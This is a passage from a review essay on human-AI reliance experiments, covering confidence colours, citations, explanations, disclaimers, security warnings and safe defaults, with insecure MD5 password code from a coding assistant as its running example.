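An interface could instead mark code according to what it does. Bappy and colleagues propose that assistants present security-sensitive suggestions differently, show alternatives and point out the assumptions behind the code, but they did not test this. Such a tool could mark code that stores passwords even when the model's confidence is high. If it marked safe and unsafe password code alike, programmers could not use the mark to tell them apart, so it would be useful only if it led to a competent check.

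### Colored numbers in a search tool

Token probabilities can be useful when an answer contains a specific fact. In the first experiment of *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool based on GPT-3.5 to choose the car with more cargo space relative to its length. On a question that the model tended to get wrong, 93% of search engine users chose correctly, compared with 47% of those using the GPT-3.5 tool. The two groups still rated their tools as about equally reliable.

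In the second experiment, 120 people used a tool based on GPT-3. One group saw plain answers. Another saw a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and a third group also saw more probable measurements in green. All three groups did well on two easy questions. On the third question, where the first answer was often wrong, accuracy was 26% with plain text, 53% with red only and 58% with both colors.

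The colors helped by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people in the two color groups who began by asking for a full comparison of the cars, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so when it was wrong. Among comparable people who saw plain text, only 2 of 19 followed up on either question. People who saw colored answers were therefore responding to a useful signal, not just asking more about everything.

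This trial was also a best case, because the researchers had given the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard question. Errors therefore usually came with low confidence, and a second query would usually produce the right number. Even so, more than 40% of people who saw colored answers chose the wrong car.

A car's length has one correct value, so a low probability for the model's number is a reasonable sign that the number is wrong. Code offers many acceptable choices at almost every step, so a correct choice can also have a low probability, which helps explain why the same kind of signal failed for code. A programmer who asks again about password storage may get the same MD5 code, because nobody has given the model the right answer.

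### Clarifying questions can reduce checking

Chatbots increasingly ask about a user's needs before answering. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects people's judgment of the answer. They had 180 people each make three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock, with the help of an AI assistant. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Every participant received one sound recommendation and two that broke a requirement they could still see on the screen.

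| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a sound answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

All these differences were statistically significant, but the difference in ratings of general trust in the assistant was not. Acceptance rose by similar amounts for sound and faulty answers, so the questions mainly made people more accepting overall. Some of the increase was justified, because the answers fit people's preferences better and fewer people asked for preference-related changes.

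People overlooked errors most often in parts of the decision that the assistant had asked about, accepting 60% of answers with such an error, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install a smart lock without help, then recommend a suitable lock that would arrive after the installation deadline. Installation may have seemed settled because the recommendation matched the person's stated preference.

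Zheng and colleagues can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a personalized answer, since the two came together. Their participants also faced no real consequences. But an assistant could cause a similar mistake in programming by asking which database a student prefers and then writing code for it that stores passwords with MD5. The student would have good evidence that the assistant had understood the request, but none that the code was safe. Asking whether real people will use the student's site might have a better effect, because the reply could change how the assistant handles security. The experiment did not include such questions.

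### The costs of showing doubt

Signs of doubt can lead people to reject right answers. In the medical experiment, when the AI's answer was right, participants in the impersonal group answered about 95% of questions correctly if it didn't hedge and 83% if it did. When the AI's answer was wrong, hedging had a larger effect, raising their accuracy from 33% to 48%. But the experiment was designed so that half of the AI's answers were wrong. If an assistant were right nine times in ten and hedged at random, the same changes in accuracy would cause more mistakes than they prevented. For every 100 hedged answers, people would make about 11 more mistakes when the assistant was right and only one or two fewer when it was wrong.

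People may also avoid a system that hedges in the first person. Participants who saw such hedges rated their willingness to use the medical assistant again at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw plain answers and 3.36 for those who saw impersonal hedges. One participant found its answers "very non-committal" and therefore hard to trust. This gives companies a reason to prefer confident wording.

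Users don't always react badly to expressed doubt, though. In the car experiment, the colors did not significantly change ratings of reliability or of the overall experience, although both averages were slightly lower. Kim and colleagues describe a study by Radensky and colleagues (2023) of music recommendations, in which accurate confidence signals increased trust the most without encouraging overreliance. The programmers in the highlighting study preferred no suggestion to one covered in highlights.

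A confidence display can also make trust more accurate without improving decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes this result from an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues, in which people could not tell right answers from wrong ones with the same confidence score. Someone with independent knowledge might still find the wrong ones, but a security novice often lacks that knowledge. In the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, better-matched wording similarly helped readers recognize doubtful answers but not replace them with correct ones.

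### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents describing how their models should behave. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says models should express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, especially when the stakes are high. It ranks giving no answer above a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model should acknowledge uncertainty where relevant and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

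These aims fit the evidence that models should hedge when their answers are more likely to be wrong, but a model may not be able to meet them. They also apply only when the model has some indication that it may be wrong. A model that presents MD5 as an ordinary way to store passwords could follow both documents and still not hedge.

*Visual uncertainty highlighting*, Microsoft's guidance for product designers, presents the edit highlights as an example of how to show doubt, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and tells teams to test them with their own users. For a coding assistant, those tests would need to include working but insecure code, because a display that helps programmers find broken code may not help them find a flaw that neither the model nor earlier users noticed.

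## Trials of citations and explanations

When an assistant expresses doubt, users learn that an answer may be wrong but not what is wrong with it. A link lets them check the answer against a source, and an explanation gives them reasons to weigh, but either can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

If the assistant ends its reply about password storage with a link, the student may open the page and compare it with the code, or may leave it unopened and take the link as a sign that some authority backs the code. Opening the page can help the student tell safe code from unsafe code, because a good page agrees with safe code and contradicts MD5. An unopened link looks the same whether the code is safe or not, so it helps only if right answers have more links than wrong ones. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that the frequency of citations did not predict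 accuracy in chatbots' answers about the news.

### Trust in citations that few people check

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their choice and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 answered in at most three sentences. Participants saw no citations, one citation or five, each a number that showed a web address when the mouse moved over it. For 110 of the people who saw citations, the addresses came from a Google search for the answer. The other 87 saw addresses taken at random from other participants' questions.

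Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant.

The evidence is thin for the claim in the paper's abstract that even random citations increased trust. In the regression, citations raised trust by 0.39 points and randomness lowered it by 0.27, so random citations raised trust by only about 0.13 points compared with no citations. The researchers did not test that difference, and it could easily be due to chance. They also treated about 3,000 ratings as independent although each person gave ten, which makes all the results look more certain than they are. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) supports the claim better. In that large experiment with a representative US sample, links and citations raised trust in AI search even when they were incorrect or invented.

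Participants in the smaller experiment hovered over a citation in only 9.8% of the answers that had one. They trusted those answers less, which Ding and colleagues describe as a decrease in trust when people checked. But this is a correlation, and people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it. Hovering also showed only an address, so it isn't evidence that anyone read the source.

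When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as for answers without citations. Finding an irrelevant citation did not make them trust the chatbot less on later questions. Nobody marked the answers as right or wrong, so the experiment can't show whether citations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Explanations and sources tested separately

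In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured the effect separately for right and wrong answers. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, and noticed that explanations, contradictions within them, and sources affected whether people relied on an answer. They then ran an online experiment with 308 American adults.

Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly. A fictional assistant called Theta gave each participant four correct answers and four incorrect ones. Its replies came with an explanation, three links, both or neither, and every participant saw each of these four formats once with a correct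 answer and once with an incorrect one. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search for themselves. The linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Explanation and sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with a right answer | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with a wrong answer | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Difference (points) | −11.0 | −4.6 | +5.2 | +3.0 |

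When people saw only the answer, they agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones, because the questions were chosen to be misleading. Adding explanations increased agreement with both. Explanations also raised people's confidence in their own answers, as longer explanations did in the quiz experiments described earlier.

Sources reduced agreement with wrong answers and increased agreement with right ones, although the increase was not statistically significant by itself. The difference between the two effects was significant (p = 0.002). Sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people still accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers that came with sources.

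The best format depends on how often the assistant is right. In the experiment, where it was right half the time, people answered about 53% of questions correctly with sources alone and 52% with both sources and an explanation. If it were right nine times in ten and people reacted the same way, they would get about 69% right with sources alone and 74% with both, even though adding the explanation would lead them to accept more of the assistant's wrong answers.

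Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. Participants were no more likely to open a link when Theta was wrong, so again, checking depended more on the person than on the answer.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% when they left the sources closed and 19.5% when there were none. So opening a good source often failed to correct the error. People who left the links closed still did slightly better than people who had no sources, which is hard to explain by checking. But participants chose whether to click, so these groups may have differed in other ways.

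Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when a source contradicted it. Another 29 said they had rejected answers because they had no sources. Rejecting unsourced answers works only if they are more likely to be wrong, which they were not in this experiment.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. The one about Brazil stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, and with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions were not assigned at random and occurred in only three questions, so something else about those questions may have made people doubt the answers.

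### Explanations compared with source passages

Opening a link takes effort, so Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, put the source text on the screen. They had 80 people each judge 20 claims as true or false. Half of the claims each person saw were true, and all came from a collection that people had written to fool others.

One group saw only the claim. A second also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw a verdict and explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from those passages. A fourth saw two explanations, one for the claim and one against it. The last group saw both the passages and the explanation shown to the third group. GPT-3.5's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

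| Share of claims judged correctly | Claim only | Passages | Explanation | Arguments for and against | Passages and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's verdict was right | 61% | 79% | 87% | 73% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 56% | 43% |

Overall, people judged 74% of claims correctly with explanations and 73% with passages, compared with 59% when they saw only the claim. They were also faster with explanations, taking about one minute per claim instead of the two and a half they took with passages. But these averages include cases where the explanation was wrong, and in those cases people were less accurate than with no help. Participants often said that an explanation looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

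Showing the passages next to the explanation did not clearly solve this. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 43% with both and 54% with passages alone, though with 16 people per group the 11-point gap is uncertain. People shown both took about as long as those shown only the passages, so they had not simply skipped the passages. Readers who already have an answer may look for support for it, but the experiment did not test this.

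Compared with explanations, passages lowered people's accuracy by 8 percentage points when the model's verdict was right and raised it by 19 when the verdict was wrong. At those rates, passages lead to more correct judgments overall only if the model is wrong more than about 30% of the time. Current models are wrong less often than that on simple facts, so explanations would probably lead to more correct judgments on average. For a security flaw, however, accepting one wrong answer can do far more harm than rejecting several right ones.

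People who caught a wrong explanation without seeing the passages most often did so because the explanation contradicted itself. This fits the result from the Theta experiment and means they mainly caught badly argued explanations.

### Arguments for and against an answer

In the same experiment, the two-sided format raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation was right. At these rates, the format improves overall accuracy only if the model is wrong more than 40% of the time.

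The drawback arises because a model can argue well for the wrong side. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. GPT-3.5 correctly placed him fifth when arguing against the claim, but wrote that he ranked third when told to argue for it. A reader who didn't know the ranking couldn't tell which of the two confident paragraphs was right.

Palod and colleagues tested more formats on people who had little chance of checking an answer themselves. They recruited 125 high school graduates, 25 for each format, and gave them difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Half of the answers were wrong.

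A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. Some participants saw the full trace, and others saw a summary like those many chatbots display. Two groups saw explanations that another model had written afterwards, which gave either arguments that the answer was right or arguments for and against it.

| Format | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference (points) |
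|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

People caught the most errors when they saw arguments for and against an answer. However, they judged 60.4% of answers correctly with either this format or the full trace, and both formats widened the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same amount. These results don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided arguments truly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The trace increased acceptance of right answers, while the two-sided arguments also reduced acceptance of wrong ones. Someone who worries more about accepting wrong answers than about rejecting right ones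 would therefore prefer the two-sided arguments.

The paper defines false trust as the share of wrong answers among those a participant judged to be right. By this measure, false trust was 47.3% with the bare answer, 43.9% with a one-sided argument, 41.9% with the reasoning trace and 40.9% with arguments on both sides. These figures contradict the paper's claim that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust compared with the bare answer. The main results include no significance tests. Each format had only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the seven-point difference in errors accepted between the bare answer and the two-sided format could easily be due to chance.

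Participants who said they could not solve a problem are the closest match to a novice facing unfamiliar security code. They judged 58.9% of answers correctly with the full trace, 56.7% with arguments on both sides and 51.2% with a one-sided argument, where guessing would give 50%. Yet participants called one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer more often than any other format (83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the trace). A company that chose explanations by user ratings could therefore pick a format that does little to help users find errors.

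### How often citations hold up and how often people open them

Users can't always expect sources as good as those in the Theta experiment. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports an analysis of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In that analysis, the cited sources did not support one in nine claims.

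Researchers also measure citation accuracy, which *DeepTRACE* (2025) defines as the share of citations whose source supports the statement beside them. In its worked example, four of seven citations are accurate, or 57%. An answer with a perfect score can still be false. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024) warns that a correctly cited passage can itself be wrong. For example, an old tutorial that recommends MD5 supports the student's code, so a link to it would count as accurate.

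People open few of these sources, though the rates vary with the setting:

| Setting | What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Google searches, March 2025 | Visits to pages with an AI Overview that led to a click on a cited source | About 1% |
| ChatGPT, 12 students judging answers | Clicks on references | About 12% |
| Theta experiment, online | Answers with sources where a participant opened at least one | 26% |
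| ChatGPT, 16 people thinking aloud | Source clicking during an observed session | 64% |

The Google figure comes from *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), for which Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues recorded the browsing of 900 American adults for a month. They counted only the first three sources in each summary, so the figure somewhat understates how often people use sources. Many searches also need no checking. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. That comparison is observational, but *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a randomized field experiment in which the summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and did not increase user satisfaction.

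*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked its 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of the answers, so they had more reason to check. They used nine chatbots in the versions available in July 2025, and clicked on ChatGPT's references most. They rated their satisfaction with most of the systems above 4 out of 5. The 64% in the last row probably reflects the presence of an observer and instructions that ruled out other searches.

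Self-reported figures for clicking links are higher than those from browsing records. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that one in four ChatGPT users in a British survey said they clicked links. This figure counts people rather than answers, so the share of answers that lead to a click could be much lower. The survey was part of a study by a publishers' association, and publishers lose income when readers don't click.

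Layout can change how much people look at sources. In *Seeing to Think?* (2026), participants wrote essays with a chatbot that displayed its sources in one of four ways. They moved the mouse over source cards 33 times on average when the cards were in a sidebar and 26 times when they were below the answer, both significantly more than in the other two layouts, which showed less at first. But the number of citations in their essays stayed about the same.

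### Linking to security guidance

None of the four main experiments in this section involved code, so any conclusions about security drawn from them are inferences. OWASP, a nonprofit organization that publishes free guidance on web security, recommends slow password hashing schemes such as Argon2 and bcrypt. A link to that advice would help the student much more than a link to an old tutorial, but only if the student opened the page and saw that it contradicts the code.

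That contradiction is harder to see than the one about Brazil, where anyone could compare two numbers. The student's code hashes the password, as the guidance recommends, so someone who doesn't know that hashing functions differ in speed could conclude that the page supports the code. The closest experimental evidence comes from the 45 participants who said they had changed their answer because a source contradicted it. But people in that experiment who opened an accurate source still got 63% of the questions wrong when the assistant was wrong, and a security novice reading technical guidance might do worse.

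Reading the guidance before seeing any code avoids part of this problem, because the reader can look for a recommended method instead of a contradiction. The highest-scoring student in the password study did this, though one student is weak evidence that it works for others.

An explanation of the MD5 code may give a novice even less to go on. The assistant could write that MD5 turns the password into a hash, so the database never contains the password itself. This is true and consistent with the code, so a reader looking for self-contradictions would find none, but it leaves out that a thief can test guesses quickly. Arguments for and against the code could supply the missing fact, but an assistant using the same format would also list objections to bcrypt, and the novice would have to judge which objections matter.

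A more direct design would have the assistant quote the relevant sentence of the guidance next to the line of code and say that the guidance recommends Argon2 but the line uses MD5. The student would then see a contradiction as plain as the one about Brazil, without opening anything. But the assistant would first have to recognize the conflict. A model that treats MD5 as normal might instead link to OWASP's page and say that its code follows the advice there, and a student who didn't open the link would have one more reason to trust the code.

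## Trials of warnings, reminders and feedback

An assistant that treats MD5 as normal will not warn the student about it, but a warning can also come from elsewhere. A company can put a caution under every answer, a separate program can scan the code for known flaws, and a software library can print an alert when someone uses an unsafe function. Such measures differ in how much they leave to the user:

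| Measure | Example for the password code | What the student still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | "The assistant can make mistakes" under every answer | Suspect this answer, find the flaw and find a replacement |
| Reminder | "Remember to consider security" before the task | Know where the danger lies and what safe code looks like |
| Forced pause | The code appears only after the student has written down how to store passwords | Know enough to have a useful idea of their own |
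| Specific warning | "MD5 is unsafe for passwords. Use Argon2" next to the line | Believe the warning and change the code |
| Safe default | A sign-up function that uses Argon2 unless the code overrides it | Nothing, if the code leaves the default alone |

A general disclaimer appears under both right and wrong answers, so people can't use it to tell which ones to doubt. It helps only if it makes them check or think again. A specific warning appears mainly on bad code, so it can help even someone who would never have found the flaw.

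### General disclaimers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a disclaimer with two other measures in an experiment with 400 people in the United States. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the law school admission test (LSAT) and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. After answering alone, they saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice and showed each about equally often.

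One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice plus a sentence that began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw improbable words highlighted in red or pink. The fourth saw reasoning that implied the recommended answer without stating it, so participants had to work it out themselves.

The following LSAT results cover only cases where a participant's first answer differed from the advice:

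| | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Switched to wrong advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| Difference (points) | 10 | 27 | 14 | 21 |

Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Acceptance of right advice also fell, though not significantly. If the assistant were right in nine out of ten such disagreements and people reacted the same way, both measures would lower the share of right choices, from about 64% with plain advice to about 53% with highlighting and 59% with implied answers.

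Only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance (p = 0.04), which Bo and colleagues measured as the ratio between the first two rows. This is surprising because it was the same under every answer and the researchers had asked participants not to use outside sources. People with the disclaimer also spent about as long on the advice as people without it.

Chance is a plausible explanation. The paper compares this ratio between an intervention and plain advice 12 times, once for each of the three interventions on the LSAT and three times for each on the jar task, using different definitions of reliance. With that many tests, one p-value below 0.05 would not be unusual even if none of the interventions worked. The disclaimer also did not clearly improve reliance on the jar task or significantly raise the share of correct final answers on the LSAT.

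The experiment also found that, on the LSAT questions, participants across all the groups gained more confidence when they made the wrong decision about the advice than when they made the right one. Among people who followed the advice, only those shown the disclaimer gained significantly less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right. If this effect is real, it is useful, because people who feel less sure are more likely to recheck the answer.

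Participants saw the disclaimer at most four times in about ten minutes. Someone who uses a chatbot every day would see it for months, and Bo and colleagues expect people to learn to ignore it. They cite an earlier classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance, and suggest disclaimers may work best for new users or in short sessions. Their own experiment was too short to measure how quickly the effect fades.

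### Making people think first

The implied answers are an example of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. In 2021, before chatbots were common, Buçinca and colleagues found that designs such as asking people to decide before they saw the AI's recommendation reduced overreliance more than showing explanations did. People tended to like the most effective designs least.

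In the jar experiment, participants in the implied-answer group had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, reliance on helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and reliance on unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. The extra work therefore reduced reliance on good and bad advice almost equally, and it made the task take much longer.

All participants, including those given plain advice, had to answer alone before seeing any advice. This forced everyone to pause, so the experiment can't show how much the pause helped. People who go straight to a chatbot may rely on it more than these participants did.

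A pause can help people who have relevant knowledge but aren't using it. In the experiment with planted insecure suggestions, one developer did a task without the assistant because seeing its code first had kept her from considering other solutions. The student with the MD5 code lacks such knowledge. If asked to propose a way to store passwords before seeing any code, they might write "use a hash", find that the assistant does the same, and feel more confident.

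### Reminders and warnings about planted MD5 advice

Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, tested a situation very close to the student's. They gave 76 freelance developers a password storage task under four conditions. In three of them, participants had a ChatGPT-like assistant that the researchers had manipulated to suggest MD5. The study examined prompts to consider security, warnings about insecure AI suggestions, and password storage guidelines from OWASP and NIST.

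Participants placed high trust in the assistant's code, even when it was insecure. Prompts, warnings and guidelines made them more aware of security, but 32% of those told that the AI's recommendation was insecure still accepted a weak implementation. They mistakenly thought it was secure, and often said they were confident in their choice.

More awareness does not necessarily lead to safer code. In the classroom experiment, students who distrusted AI code still submitted it. Measuring how much the warnings helped would require comparing the 32% with the acceptance rate among people who received the same MD5 advice without a warning.

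The figure may also come from very few people. If the researchers divided the 76 participants evenly, each condition had 19, and six of 19 is 32%. In that case, the true rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 54%.

These participants thought the code was safe, so they did not knowingly take a risk. Some may have seen MD5 in many tutorials and trusted that experience more than the warning. Repeating the warning would probably have little effect on them, but explaining that a thief can test MD5 guesses very quickly might change their minds.

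Real assistants often give better advice than the one in the MD5 trial did. *Saltzer & Schroeder for 2030* (2024) reports a small test in which researchers asked ChatGPT five times how to store a password securely, and four of the answers used bcrypt. The MD5 trial therefore shows how people react to bad advice, not how often they receive it.

Reminders may work better when they name the task. In the later password study by Yardim and colleagues, the sentence "Please ensure that the user password is stored securely" considerably raised freelancers' scores. Jost and colleagues asked their developers only to pay attention to security, and nearly all of them left their websites open to forged requests. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies differ in more than the reminder. But "security" covers dozens of dangers, and a general reminder helps only with those a person already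 knows about.

A reminder to the programmer also has no effect on the assistant unless the programmer passes it on. Few of the developers Mousavi and colleagues studied did so. When developers asked Copilot specifically about security, it sometimes suggested safer code but did not reliably find or fix every mistake.

### Warnings that include safer code

In *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018) tested security warnings in PyCrypto, an encryption library for Python. They modified the library to print a warning when a program used a weak cipher, ECB mode or an old hash function such as MD5. The warning showed the line that had triggered it, described the danger, offered safer code, explained how to turn the warning off and linked to further reading. An ordinary test run could therefore reveal a security flaw even when the code worked.

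The 53 participants had nearly 16 years of development experience on average and received no pay. Their two tasks were to create and store an encryption key and to encrypt a text. None had an AI assistant. Some used the modified library and the others the original.

Participants who saw the warning made 8 of 11 insecure solutions secure. In the group with the original library, only 1 of 22 comparable solutions became secure. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), although the calculation treats two solutions by the same person as independent. Five more people saw a warning but did not finish the study. Counting them as failures would lower the success rate from 73% to 50%, still far above the 5% in the other group.

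Of the eight repaired solutions, three used the suggested code and five used a different secure mode, in two cases apparently because the participants had trouble getting the suggested code to run. Of the three participants whose solutions remained insecure, two ignored the warning and one tried to turn it off.

The experiment had no group that saw the warning without the replacement code, so we can't tell how much the replacement contributed. Participants failed to act on 27% of the warnings, close to the 32% in the MD5 trial. The studies are too small and too different to compare directly, but they don't suggest that replacement code gets people to act on every warning.

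There are still good reasons to expect a specific warning with a replacement to work better than a general caution. A general caution leaves the user to find the flaw, judge how serious it is and choose a remedy, and a security novice may be unable to do any of these. A good specific warning provides all three. Bappy and colleagues cite research in which developers avoided scanning tools because the warnings did not give them enough context to act on. Gorski and colleagues describe an experiment in which users of FixDroid, a tool that highlights insecure Android code and offers quick fixes, wrote significantly more secure code than people without it.

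Warnings also work better when people can't easily overlook them. Gorski and colleagues cite a study of fraudulent websites in which active warnings were more effective than passive ones. A disclaimer under a chatbot's answer is passive, because the user can copy the code without reading it. A warning that blocked the copy button until the user responded would be active. However, frequent interruptions over harmless code would soon annoy people.

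The replacement a warning suggests must also suit the purpose. The modified PyCrypto recommended SHA-512 in place of MD5. SHA-512 is reasonable for many uses, but it is also fast to compute, so a student who followed the advice would still be storing passwords insecurely. The student might also feel safer after fixing the problem the warning described. The library could detect that a program used MD5, but not that the text being hashed was a password.

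The warnings covered only 24 of the 44 insecure solutions in the two groups, so nearly half would have remained even if everyone had followed every warning. For example, the warnings did not cover programs that used a fixed value where each encrypted message needed a new random one.

Evidence is mixed on whether the warnings helped people judge their own code. In the encryption task, everyone who saw a warning correctly assessed whether their final solution was secure. In the other group, 66% of assessments were correct where the warning would have applied. But in the key storage task, 73% of assessments were correct with the modified library, compared with 100% with the original. The numbers are too small to tell whether the absence of a warning falsely reassured people.

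### Safe defaults

A safe default protects people who never think about security. Among developers without a tool in the experiment with planted suggestions, Python's defaults protected most from command injection. PyCrypto had an unsafe default, ECB mode, so programmers could end up with insecure encryption by not choosing another mode.

Password storage often lacks a safe default. According to *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), cryptographic frameworks make programmers opt in to secure password storage. Programmers who don't know that passwords need special treatment have no reason to look for this option. A sign-up function that always used Argon2 or bcrypt would protect their users without requiring them to heed a warning or judge an assistant's advice.

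Secure defaults are especially useful against dangers that few programmers consider, such as forged requests. A web framework that checked for forged requests automatically would probably have protected many of the websites in the Gemini experiment.

An assistant can undo a safe default, though. The settings `shell=True` and `verify=False` each turn off a protection that Python or one of its libraries normally provides. A novice who pastes in such a line may not know the protection existed. Library makers could reduce this risk by making unsafe settings harder to use, or by printing a specific warning when a program uses one.

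Programmers can also give the assistant safer defaults. A guide from OpenSSF (2025), a foundation that works on the security of open-source software, contains standing instructions for coding assistants, such as to avoid storing sensitive data in plain text, use well-known libraries and mark unfinished code for a security review. Programmers can save such instructions so they don't have to remember them for each request.

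How well standing instructions work still depends on how precise they are and how well the model follows them. A ban on plain text would still allow MD5, because an MD5 hash is not plain text. In the tests of models described earlier, asking for security greatly improved small programs but helped much less in large projects. Standing instructions may therefore be more useful for the student's login page than for a company's main product.

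### Automatic checks in the assistant

An assistant could also run a security scanner on its code and fix the flaws before showing the code to the user. This could work well, since GPT-4 addressed far more of the flaws in the Stack Overflow questions when researchers gave it a scanner's description of each flaw.

That result is a best case, because the researchers had used the same scanner to select the flawed code. Scanners mostly search for known patterns and miss other flaws. *Insecure by design?* (Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, 2026), a briefing paper that reports no new measurements, argues that AI-written code can contain familiar vulnerabilities in unfamiliar forms that these tools overlook. It also warns that the volume of generated code can overwhelm human reviewers.

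Researchers who study code security often don't rely on scanners alone. In the Gemini experiment, two people independently examined every submission and discussed any disagreements. They then ran two scanners to check for anything they had missed.

Design flaws are especially hard for scanners to find. The profile function with the missing identity check contained no obviously dangerous command, and a scanner can't determine that the check is necessary without information about who may change what. A language model might infer those permissions from the rest of the project. Coding agents can often find flaws in their own code when prompted, but it is unknown how many false alarms they would raise.

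False alarms teach people to ignore warnings. Gorski and colleagues cite a study in which false alarms and complicated messages discouraged developers from using scanners. AI help does not always improve repairs. Yardim and colleagues cite an experiment by Tony and colleagues in which participants fixed vulnerabilities more effectively without a development assistant than with one.

A novice may also take a scanner's "No problems found" to mean that the code is secure, when it means only that the scanner did not find the flaws it looks for. One programmer in the highlighting experiment made the same mistake by assuming that unmarked code was fine.

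Suppose 40 of 100 programs are insecure, and a scanner finds half of the insecure ones without raising any false alarms. Of the 80 programs that pass, 20 are still insecure. Passing the scan therefore lowers the chance that a program is insecure from 40% to 25%, but does not guarantee that it is secure.

The scanner's overall effect on security also depends on the checks it replaces. If programmers fix everything it finds, 20 of the 40 insecure programs remain. A novice who would have found two on their own is much better off with the scanner, even if they stop checking. But a team whose expert reviewer would have found 30 is worse off if it skips the review because the scan was clean.
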